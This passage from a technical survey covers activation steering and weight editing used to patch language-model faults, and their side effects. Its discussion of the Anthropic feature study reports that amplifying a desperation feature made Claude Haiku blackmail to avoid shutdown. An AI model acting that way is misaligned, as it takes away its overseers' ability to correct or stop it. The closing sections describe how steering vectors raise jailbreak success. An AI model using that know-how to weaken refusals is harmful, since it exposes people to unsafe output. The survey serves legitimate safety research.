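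‖ΔH − R‖² + a penalty on the size of Δ

where the columns of H are activations on harmful prompts and every column of R is r.

Suppose that the harmless prompts in the sample all have activations of the form (x, 0), and a harmful prompt has (2, 1). Δ can then act only on the second entry. If we ignore the penalty, Δ multiplies r by that entry, so the harmful prompt receives all of r and the sampled harmless ones receive nothing. But a harmless prompt unlike those in the sample might have the activation (2, 0.5) and would receive half of r. The guarantee, like AlphaEdit's, covers only inputs that resemble the sample.

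*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) argues that a developer would struggle to explain why AlphaSteer steered a particular prompt, because its behavior depends on three interdependent estimation steps. The paper's own method scales the steering by a single number computed for each token, so the developer can see which tokens triggered it. It also gave better trade-offs than AlphaSteer on all three models in the comparison.

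### The Assistant Axis

All four methods target refusal. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) used capping against a broader fault, in which a chatbot stops behaving like the helpful assistant its developer trained and takes on another character.

Lu and colleagues studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With another model's help, they drew up 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and five system prompts for each. They paired each prompt with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model decided whether each answer was in character, and they discarded those that weren't. They then averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers to get vectors for the roles. They also collected 1,200 answers in the model's ordinary voice.

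PCA on the role vectors produced much the same first principal component in every model, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The model's ordinary voice was almost at the consultants' end of this component, but nearer the middle of the other leading components. The Assistant Axis is the average activation in the ordinary voice minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. It resembles the first component (the cosine similarity is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model), but that component is not guaranteed to have the same meaning in another model.

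Lu and colleagues confirmed by steering that the axis influences behavior. When they pushed Qwen away from the Assistant end and told it to act as an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. They tested the opposite push on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for similar questions without the character. Pushing toward the Assistant end cut the harmful answers considerably, mostly because the model gave a harmless answer on the same topic.

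Models also moved along the axis when nobody was attacking them. In conversations with simulated users, they stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, and mostly when helping with writing, but drifted away in therapy-like and philosophical conversations about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell. Answers further from the Assistant end tended to precede more harmful behavior (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Distance alone didn't determine harm, since the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

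To choose the floor for capping, Lu and colleagues measured values along the axis in 912,000 sampled answers, some in character and some in the ordinary voice, and tried four percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and chose layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls capping a light-touch intervention that leaves most behavior untouched. That seems a little generous. The floor is the 25th percentile, which is roughly the average value for ordinary Assistant answers, so the cap probably raises a good share of ordinary activations too. That is a stronger intervention than catching only rare extremes.

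The reported reduction in harmful answers is nearly 60% in the paper's text but roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the study, gives the underlying rates: harmful answers fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama. Those are reductions of 51% and 49%, so the lower figure is probably right.

The capped models did about as well as the originals on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Qwen's mathematics score rose from 81% to 83%, and Llama's emotional intelligence score rose from 83.1% to 84.1%. But Lu and colleagues chose the floor and the layers based on results from these tests and the attack prompts, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. The capped models also still gave harmful answers to at least a third of the attacks.

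The team also replayed whole conversations with the cap on. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. The unmodified model replied, "You're touching the edges of something real." The capped model was more measured and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, a distressed user told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the unmodified model endorsed the idea. With the cap, Llama recognized serious distress and suggested that the user also seek contact with other people. Because the replays reused the original user messages, they can't show how the conversations would have continued after the better answers.

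None of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model, and Lu and colleagues tested capping on only two of them. They describe using such interventions in production as an open challenge.

### Steering toward honesty

In April 2026, Herbster and colleagues tested related rules on a narrower trait. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a role and a mistake it had supposedly made, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and told it either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. They extracted an honesty direction v and the classifier's boundary m from 50 such scenarios.

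Their baseline adds a fixed vector to every token. Two new rules, Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) and Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP), change a token only if its value along the direction, ρ = h·v, is below m. StTP moves the token to a fixed target s, while StMP moves it across the boundary in proportion to how far below it was:

StTP: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

StMP: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

With v = (1, 0), m = 2 and α = 1, StMP moves (0.5, 3) to (3.5, 3) but moves (1.9, 3) only to (2.1, 3). StTP with a target of 4 moves both points to (4, 3), so it shifts the borderline point, (1.9, 3), by 2.1, compared with 0.2 under StMP.

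On 112 test scenarios, a judge model gave Llama an average honesty score of 93 out of 100 when Llama was prompted to be honest and 24 when it was prompted to deflect. With the deflection prompt, steering at layer 26 of 80 raised the score to 75 with the fixed vector, 77 with StTP and 62 with StMP. Coherence fell from 94 to between 87 and 89.

The fixed vector reduced scores on three general benchmarks and made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. StMP did the least damage. StTP also reduced Llama's ability somewhat, because many tokens from ordinary tasks lie near or below the honesty boundary. The rule treats them as dishonest and moves them all the way to the target. The best setting placed that target 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer, where the standard deviation is for averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. A cap would have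 raised the ordinary-task tokens only to the boundary.

Herbster and colleagues then applied the same direction to other kinds of dishonesty. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs, StTP raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. In a text version of the game Among Us, in which hidden impostors must lie to win, steering only the impostors raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95%.

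The edit was also tested on a copy of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data. It raised the copy's MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%, well above the 56.3% the model had scored before the fine-tuning, so it made the copy more honest than the original instead of restoring it. The extra honesty may be welcome, but a developer who wanted only to undo the damage would have to find a weaker setting.

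### Choosing a feature to steer

A developer can also take a ready-made direction from a set of features like those of a sparse autoencoder, but similar-looking features can have quite different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes a model that activated two features when asked the color of grass. Both respond to green things and make words for green more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second feature feeds mainly into later features for hex codes, the numbers that specify colors on web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about green's hex value.

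The researchers therefore tested whether a feature's connections to later features help predict its effect. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which altered the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 meant Opus ranked the right feature first and 1 meant it ranked it last, so random guessing would average 0.5. When Opus saw only the texts that most strongly activate each feature, it scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the later features improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words that each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample, but a feature's label still isn't a reliable basis for choosing which feature to edit.

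In the same note, the researchers strengthened several features of Claude Haiku 4.5 that seemed to concern desperation. They tested these in a fictional scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature made the model use blackmail. The others were connected to features about discussing desperation, so suppressing one of them might seem like a fix but have no effect.

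Some models are built with concepts that can be adjusted while the model runs. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, which passes everything it generates through a layer of labeled concepts. The company suppressed concepts active in harmful answers and copied in the concept pattern of a refusal. This reduced the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 29% in a comparison that used only harmful prompts. Copying in the refusal pattern on harmless requests would presumably block those too, so developers still need a good way to decide when to apply the method.

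### Serving the edit

In research code, an activation edit is usually a forward hook, a short function that the software runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. The hook receives the residual stream for every token in the current batch, and the next layer takes the hook's output as its input. Herbster and colleagues use a hook that computes each token's value along the direction and adds the required shift to tokens below the boundary. The developer can store the vector and its settings in a small file next to the checkpoint.

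The effect depends on which tokens the hook changes. The fixed honesty vector raised Llama's score to 75 when it acted on both the prompt and the answer, but only to 38 when it acted on the answer alone. But editing the prompt complicates caching. Servers often save time by keeping the attention results for text that many requests share, such as a long system prompt. Those results depend on whether the edit was on, so the server needs a separate cache for each setting.

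These edits require little arithmetic. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 entries in its residual stream, so capping one token's activations at 16 layers takes roughly 260,000 multiplications, compared with about 70 billion for the model's other work on that token. AlphaSteer needs more because it multiplies by a full matrix, which takes 67 million multiplications per layer, or about 1.5% of the model's work over 16 layers.

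*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured running times on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps. With one small model, a sample took 25.66 seconds without steering and 25.73 seconds with an added vector. Steering through a sparse autoencoder added between 5% and 51% across the models, because it also requires running the encoder and decoder. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that preparing its method takes about 15 minutes and no more GPU memory than ordinary use of the model. For a commercial service, engineering may be the larger expense, because heavily optimized serving software doesn't always have a place to insert a hook.

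Servers process many requests in one batch, but the hook can multiply its shift by a different number for each, so one customer's request can run with the full edit while another's runs without it. To do the same with a weight edit, the developer would have to keep a second set of weights available. The developer can switch the activation edit off for everyone by setting all those numbers to zero or removing the hook.

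Developers can also use the hook for monitoring. Lu and colleagues suggest tracking the value along the Assistant Axis during deployment as a sign that a model is drifting, and a developer could log each time a cap takes effect.

Only whoever runs the model controls changes to its activations. Customers of a closed model can't reach the activations, and people who download an open-weight model can leave out the hook, the code that makes the changes. A developer releasing open weights could instead save a constant addition in them as a bias (a fixed vector that a layer adds to its output) or use weight ablation to remove a direction. But capping and CAST require a calculation during each run that a model's standard software doesn't include.

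The developer needs to recompute the edit for each new checkpoint, because training changes the weights and therefore the activations that the old vector was built from. The best layer, strength and threshold can change too. Strengths aren't on a common scale across models, so when Canesse and colleagues tuned the AST vector, they chose 0.25 for Mistral 7B and 550 for Gemma 4B. Herbster and colleagues also found that the best layer depends on the model family, so each new model needs its own search. To save compute, they suggest concentrating on the middle layers and using a small test set.

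A direction may still work after smaller changes to the model. The honesty vector that worked on the misaligned copy of Llama came from the original model, and it also helped an investigating AI expose hidden behaviors in copies trained not to confess them. That gives a developer some reason to try the old vector after light fine-tuning. However, the result covers one trait in one model. Recomputing the vector takes little work, so it is safer to do that and repeat the calibration each time.

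## Loss of general ability

Even a carefully calibrated edit can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the fault it is meant to fix, such as school mathematics. Some studies measured no loss, while in others the edited model could no longer write readable text.

### Why a local edit has distant effects

The usual explanation is superposition. Because the directions of a model's concepts can't all be at right angles, moving the activations along one direction changes their values along others. If v is the direction of the edit and u is another concept's direction, both of length one, adding αv changes the value along u by

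α(u·v)

A model that represents three concepts in a two-dimensional space can at best place their directions 120 degrees apart, which makes the dot product of any two −0.5. A push of 4 along one direction then lowers the value along each of the other two by 2.

A real model has many more dimensions, but also many more concepts. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small model whose residual stream has 3,072 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of about 0.018, so a push of 12 along one feature shifts a typical other feature by only about 0.2. But the push shifts thousands of features at once, and related concepts probably overlap more than random directions do. Later layers can absorb some small shifts, because a neuron whose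 input is well below zero stays off. A stronger push switches more neurons on or off, which may be why the damage often rises steeply with strength.

Weight edits spread because every token passes through the edited matrix, whatever the topic. Further edits to the same matrix then add up. If Δ₁ to Δₙ are the successive changes,

‖Δ₁ + … + Δₙ‖² = Σ‖Δᵢ‖² + 2 Σ⟨Δᵢ, Δⱼ⟩

where the second sum runs over every pair of changes, and ⟨Δᵢ, Δⱼ⟩ multiplies two changes entry by entry and adds up the results. If the changes are unrelated, the second sum is close to zero, and 100 edits of equal size move the weights 10 times as far as one. If the changes all point the same way, 100 edits move the weights 100 times as far.

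ROME edits appear to partly reinforce one another. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured this on GPT-2 XL in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. The sum of the absolute changes to the edited weights was about 7 times as large after 15 edits as after one. With edits of equal size, it would have been about 3.9 times as large if the edits were unrelated and 15 times as large if they were identical. After 15 edits, 52% of those weights had changed by more than 17% of their original value, compared with 10% after one edit.

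### The first weight editors

Researchers originally tested editing methods on the new facts, paraphrases of them and neighboring facts. Gu and colleagues also tested edited models on eight unrelated tasks, including mathematical reasoning, question answering, summarization and sentiment analysis. They tried four editing methods on GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-weight LLaMA models. Scores fluctuated but fell as edits accumulated. The worst method, KN, changes neurons it identifies as linked to a fact, and a single edit with it reduced scores to almost zero on every task.

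Gu and colleagues blamed overfitting: the editors change the weights too much, so the model fits the new fact too closely. Their remedy, RECT, scores each entry of an update by its size relative to the weight it changes:

δ = |ΔW / W|

RECT keeps the entries with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Adding 0.01 to a weight of 0.5 gives a δ of 0.02, so RECT would probably drop that entry, but adding 0.01 to a weight of 0.02 gives a δ of 0.5, so it would probably keep that one. Keeping the top 40% of entries retained more than 94% of the editing performance and preserved more ability on most of the other tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. Gu and colleagues left open whether RECT would keep working after more edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that models edited with RECT fell to near zero on a set of language tasks within about 4,000 edits.

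Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) set out to find how many edits a model can take. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, they applied edits one after another and tested the models on MMLU, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Their editors included MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes, and PMET, a relative of MEMIT. The MMLU scores, in percent, show how much the answer depends on the editor and the model:

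| Editor and model | No edits | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama2-7B | 45.9 | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | not reported |
| MEMIT, Llama2-7B | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 |
| PMET, Llama2-7B | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| MEND, Llama2-7B | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 0 |
| PMET, Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

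MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A score near zero means the model no longer gives usable answers. After 10,000 edits, the models Li and colleagues tested replied to everything with empty text or random characters.

Li and colleagues concluded that most editors are safe for no more than a few dozen edits. That describes ROME well, but PMET left Llama2-7B almost unharmed after 1,000 edits and ruined Mistral-7B within 20. The study also focused on general ability rather than on whether the edits worked, so an editor could have scored well partly by changing very little.

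The claim that larger models are more resistant looks weak. The tests used the Pythia models, which range from 160 million to 12 billion weights. After ten ROME edits, MMLU accuracy was 25% for the model with about a billion weights but below 3% for the two largest. All the Pythia models scored close to chance before any edits, so these MMLU results could show a collapse but not a gradual loss of knowledge.

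An average score can also hide damage to facts about particular groups of people. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) built a set of 3,516 edits to biographical facts and used it to test three editing methods. They tested MEMIT on five models and the other two methods on GPT-J. In one example, they changed one man's native language from Dutch to English, then asked the model for Barack Obama's native language. They measured how much more likely the model was to give the right answer than the wrong one, and whether this gap shrank after the edit.

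Overall, the edits lowered the models' confidence in facts about Asian and African people in particular. When MEND changed one person's citizenship to an African or Asian country, GPT-J's confidence in the citizenship of Black and East Asian people from those continents fell. Its confidence in the citizenship of North Americans fell less, perhaps because the training data covered them more thoroughly. Plain fine-tuning, however, did the most harm to facts about people from North America and Europe.

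Edits also affected other facts about the same person. Changing someone's gender, citizenship or birthplace was especially likely to disturb the model's knowledge of their field of work. In longer texts, edits to gender and citizenship led to more sexist and xenophobic statements. These results fit the idea that representations overlap. If a model links citizenship to race, it is hard to edit one without disturbing the other.

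### How far newer editors have moved the limit

By 2026, the best editors could make thousands of factual edits without an obvious collapse. Several of them limit how far the edits add up. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, choose the weights W that minimize

Σ‖WKᵢ − Vᵢ‖² + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖WK₀ − V₀‖²

The first term is the error on all the edits so far. The second penalizes distance from the original weights W₀, and the third penalizes changes to the outputs for a sample of inputs K₀. AlphaEdit instead allows no changes to the outputs for its sample.

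After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model preferred the new answer 89.9% of the time with this method and 66.8% with AlphaEdit. The model also kept more of its ability in general knowledge, mathematics, coding and language understanding with this method. With AlphaEdit, it scored well on these tests at first, but its scores later fell. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods made the edits about equally well.

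Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *More Edits, More Stable* why some recent editors last longer. For each edit, these editors compute a gradient g, which describes how the output of the edited matrix should change to make the new answer more likely. They then standardize it using the mean m and standard deviation σ of the gradients so far:

g′ = (g − m) / σ

Subtracting the mean removes what the edits have in common, which would otherwise add up fastest. In the experiments, successive updates were nearly at right angles to each other and stayed limited in size, while AlphaEdit's updates kept growing. Ma and colleagues' editor, StableEdit, starts with practice edits to better estimate the mean and spread.

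With StableEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed close to its original performance through 30,000 edits. Two other editors that standardize gradients also largely preserved performance. However, the tests were five tasks from GLUE, a language benchmark that covers skills such as judging sentiment and recognizing paraphrases, and did not measure mathematics or coding. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* used similar tasks and found that its method lasted through all 20,877 edits in its test, with a noticeable decline on one task.

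These counts also depend on how the researchers group the edits. Ma and colleagues applied 100 at a time, so 20,000 edits meant only 200 changes to the weights. AlphaEdit's accuracy on the new facts was still 86% on Llama-3 after those edits. In *MEMOIR* (2025), which used the same set of facts, its accuracy was only 2% after 7,000 edits. Batch size may explain much of this gap. A developer who patches faults as they appear would make many small updates, so results from large batches may be too optimistic.

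The scoring method can also make an editing method look better than it is. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) compares teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct beginning of the answer and checks each next token, with ordinary generation, in which the model writes the whole answer itself. Teacher forcing gave higher scores, and the difference grew as edits accumulated. Existing editing methods still got substantially worse over 1,000 edits in these tests.

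An editing method that preserves general ability is of little use if its edits don't work. When Ma and colleagues removed the standardization from StableEdit, Mistral-7B scored 39.13% on the new facts after 20,000 edits, compared with 39.14% before any editing. The updates had become too small to teach the model anything, so they also had hardly any side effects.

For a safety patch, the size of each edit may matter more than the number of edits. These studies edited short facts, but just one of Eswar and colleagues' refusal edits badly damaged a model's mathematical ability. So if a model keeps its general ability after 30,000 factual edits, that is weak evidence that it would keep it after one large change to its behavior.

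### Steering refusal through features

An activation edit can interfere with every answer while it is on, though it doesn't accumulate in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusal features in Phi-3 Mini by asking the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. The team amplified these features, measured the effect on 250 other prompts, and chose the one that raised refusal most consistently. In the main experiment, they fixed its value at 10 or 12.

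| Measure | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of unsafe prompts (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the steering value from 10 to 12 increased the refusal rate by about 5 points but lowered the MMLU score by almost 23. The steered model also refused many more harmless prompts, but refusals don't explain the lower benchmark scores, because O'Brien and colleagues found none among the benchmark answers. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it picked option C far too often. Accuracy fell in every broad subject area, including harmless ones such as mathematics.

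Distortion from an imperfect autoencoder seems unlikely to have caused these losses, because the team added back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Turning up a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, could do even more damage than turning up the refusal feature. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore seem to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever its subject.

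Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. Steering raised its refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 60% to 80%, but its scores fell from 68% to 59% on MMLU and from 79% to 61% on mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues used fairly small autoencoders and suggest that larger ones with more specific features might allow more precise steering.

### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports a similar loss of ability from editing character traits, and a way to avoid most of it during training. The researchers studied three traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. An automated process takes a trait's name and a short description and writes prompts that encourage or discourage the trait. The persona vector is the usual difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of answers.

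They then fine-tuned the models on data that would bring out these traits. Some of the data looked fairly innocent. For example, training on wrong answers to mathematics questions made the models more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up.

Subtracting the persona vector from the activations after training reversed the change in character, but it also lowered MMLU scores. The alternative, preventative steering, adds the unwanted persona vector only during fine-tuning.

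Adding the evil direction during training removes the reason for the weights to change. Suppose that fitting the training examples requires the value along that direction to rise by 3. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change until they produce that increase. If the software already adds 3, the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the value returns to normal when the software stops adding it. The method limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU. The finished model runs without steering, so its activations aren't altered while it answers.

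In a follow-up, the team tested whether preventative steering also blocks useful learning. They fine-tuned Qwen on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 different questions and answers. Learning unfamiliar facts could make the model more likely to make things up, since it wouldn't otherwise have stated either the facts or an invention. The fine-tuning did have this effect.

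Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. The researchers tested two steering methods, each just strong enough to bring fabrication back to its original level. Subtracting the vector after training cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering left accuracy at 79% and largely preserved MMLU scores.

The team also checked for harm when the training data was clean. In a preliminary run on correct medical advice, Qwen scored 72.4% on MMLU before training, 72.3% after preventative steering against evil, and 68.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

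Preventative steering requires a training run, so it can't immediately repair a deployed model. It is more useful when a developer is about to fine-tune a model and knows which trait might get worse. The evidence comes from two fairly small models, and MMLU was the only measure of general ability.

### Steering three attention heads

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, tried to reduce the loss of general ability by changing where the edit acts. The residual stream collects the output of every earlier layer, so a vector built from it also includes differences unrelated to the trait. They therefore looked for the parts of the model that first write the trait into the stream.

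The attention part of a layer consists of parallel units called heads, each of which adds its own contribution to the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues computed a separate persona vector for each head and measured how much it contributed to the layer's overall persona vector. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B stood out for all six traits tested, which included evil, sycophancy and humor. Llama-3.1-8B had three such heads in layer 14. The researchers call them Style Modulation Heads.

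Setting the outputs of high-contribution attention heads to zero in Qwen sharply reduced the traits but left coherence and MMLU scores stable. Removing random heads didn't reduce the traits, so the selected heads seem to help produce them.

The team then compared steering these heads with steering the residual stream and other sites. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The team scored each method by its average control over the trait while coherence stayed at 80 or above. When they suppressed humor in Llama, steering the heads scored 100, and steering the residual stream after the MLP scored 40.7.

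The heads were the best place to edit in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. All three exceptions on Llama involved strengthening a harmful trait, which a safety patch wouldn't do. Two larger models had similar heads, but these were spread over several layers, so a developer may need to edit more than three heads in a large commercial model.

### Why some edits show no loss

Several activation edits described earlier caused little or no measured loss of general ability. Capping along the Assistant Axis, for example, barely changed benchmark scores, and two of the methods in *PatchBench* would act only on requests that seem harmful. These edits interfere less with ordinary work than forcing a feature to 12 on every input. O'Brien and colleagues themselves propose steering only when a prompt classifier is uncertain.

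When only some requests trigger an edit, a good benchmark score is easier to achieve but less informative. If mathematics questions never trigger the edit, the mathematics score can't fall. But that score doesn't measure how well the model answers requests that do trigger the edit, such as a harmless question about poisons.

Herbster and colleagues' honesty experiments support this account, because the fixed vector did more damage than StMP, which moves only tokens below a boundary, on the same trait and model. The two methods differed in both strength and selectivity, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

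Where the edit is applied may help explain why two studies of persona vectors seem to disagree. Anthropic found that subtracting the vectors lowered MMLU scores, while Izawa and colleagues, using the same two models, found that scores moved by less than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination. In its experiment on new facts, Anthropic steered at every layer, whereas Izawa and colleagues steered one layer at a time. They also steered only the answer tokens, and an MMLU answer can be a single letter.

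That stable MMLU score was misleading, because the steered models' longer answers, the kind people actually use, had already become incoherent. A test of instruction following also missed the early stages of the breakdown, and perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the original model, didn't reliably track it. Suresh and Hariharan similarly found that AlphaEdit scored well on its edits while the text the model generated freely often broke down.

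## Damage to other safeguards

An edit can make a model easier to misuse even if the model stays fluent and good at mathematics. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B toward shorter answers with a vector unrelated to safety. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, rose from 24.5% to 32.5%, averaged over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals).

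### Steering in random directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether a steering direction has to be meaningful to damage a model's safeguards. They gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories. Without steering, the models gave no harmful answers. The team then drew directions at random and added a multiple of each to every token's activations at one layer. Another model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe.

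Steering activations in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. These figures are from the revised 2026 version of the paper; the first version gave 2–27%. On Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 random directions produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time on average, with a rate of 13% for requests about fraud and 0.1% for sexual content. Steering at this strength lowered the model's MMLU score by less than 1%, so the damage would have been hard to detect with a test of general knowledge.

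Part of the cause may be that the added vector weakens any signal that the request is harmful. The vector was three quarters as long as the average activation, and a random direction is nearly at right angles to the existing activation, so adding it makes the activation about √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times as long. Models rescale activations before each layer processes them, which shrinks the original content to about 80% of its former strength. Korznikov and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that steering disrupts the early and middle layers, where the model is still computing whether to refuse. Steering late layers did much less harm.

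Directions with a clear meaning were no safer. Korznikov and colleagues also tried 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, and 817 of them produced a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests. The worst features had harmless-sounding labels such as "brand identity". When the team amplified the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public steering service, at its default settings, Llama gave harmful answers that opened with a disclaimer or were framed as fiction. A test that only checks for refusal phrases could count such answers as safe.

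No feature worked on more than 35 of the requests, and success in one category was a poor predictor of success in the others. A developer therefore can't show that a vector is safe by testing it on a handful of harmful requests.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

A direction extracted for a particular trait can have a much larger effect, either raising or lowering the success rate of attacks. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using plain harmful requests and two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, attack success rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were typically below 15 points.

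What a trait means was a poor guide to its effect. Steering toward sycophancy generally raised attack success, as one might guess, but steering toward coordinating with other AIs lowered it, and so did steering toward opposition to gay rights. The cosine similarity between the trait's vector v and the refusal direction r predicted the effect much better. For each vector, Li and colleagues computed how fast attack success (ASR) rises with steering strength,

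slope = (ASR at 1.5 − ASR at −1.5) / 3

and fitted a line to the results for each model:

slope = γ₀ + γ₁ · cos(v, r)

Under one of the two templates, this line explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen 3B. In Qwen 32B, γ₁ was −193, so a vector with a cosine of −0.1 with refusal would add about 19 points more attack success per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to refusal. In Llama 2 7B, the difference would be about 4 points.

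If steering toward prejudice strengthens refusal, a patch that steers away from prejudice will probably weaken it. A patch that subtracts sycophancy may make the model harder to attack but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The team found that a vector aligned with refusal sharply increased false refusals, while one pointing in the opposite direction reduced them.

*The Rogue Scalpel* seems to contradict this explanation, because its 30 most harmful features had an average cosine of only about 0.03 with a known refusal direction, close to what random directions would give. But both accounts could well be right if overlap with refusal makes some vectors worse than others and a large enough push does damage in any direction. The slope above would miss damage that occurs in both directions, because it is the difference between steering forward and backward. If a push in either direction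 raised attack success from 5% to 25%, the slope would be zero. Li and Kasneci later saw something like this in Llama 3.1 8B, where one kind of jailbreak succeeded 30 points more often at a strength of 1.5 and 24 points more often at −1.5.

Overlap with a single refusal direction can't be the whole cause. When Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lay along that direction, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed.

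### Repairs that pass the obvious test

A developer who steers a model to refuse less will naturally check that it still refuses harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that this check can be misleading. They used five methods to reduce over-refusal in four models of up to 8 billion weights. Then they tested each steered model on plain harmful requests and on 2,500 jailbreak attempts, made by combining 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B the results were:

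| Method | Hard harmless requests answered | Safe answers, plain harmful requests | Safe answers, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference of averages | 58% | 93% | 27% |
| Linear classifier | 75% | 87% | 25% |
| Vector trained on good answers | 22% | 98% | 36% |
| Classifier and training combined | 48% | 94% | 32% |
| Partial orthogonalization | 100% | 94% | 30% |

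The steered models handled plain harmful requests almost as safely as before, but their resistance to jailbreaks fell by 19 to 30 points. The paper reports most of this range as a 35–55% loss relative to the starting value of 55%. The other three models lost 5 to 18 points.

The researchers had tried to prevent this damage. Partial orthogonalization extracts one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, and removes much of the overlap before editing. For the other methods, they included harmful requests with proper refusals among the examples. Leaving those requests out gave similar results, so including them seems to have offered little protection.

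Goyal and Daumé say that the methods that reduce over-refusal most also tend to weaken resistance most. The table only loosely supports this. The trained vector made over-refusal worse on the hard requests and still lowered resistance by 19 points, while partial orthogonalization reduced over-refusal the most without causing the largest drop in resistance.

Their plot of the activations suggests a better explanation. A good jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, and the activations for the disguised requests lay close to those for harmless ones. A vector that pushes activations in that region toward compliance will affect both kinds of request.

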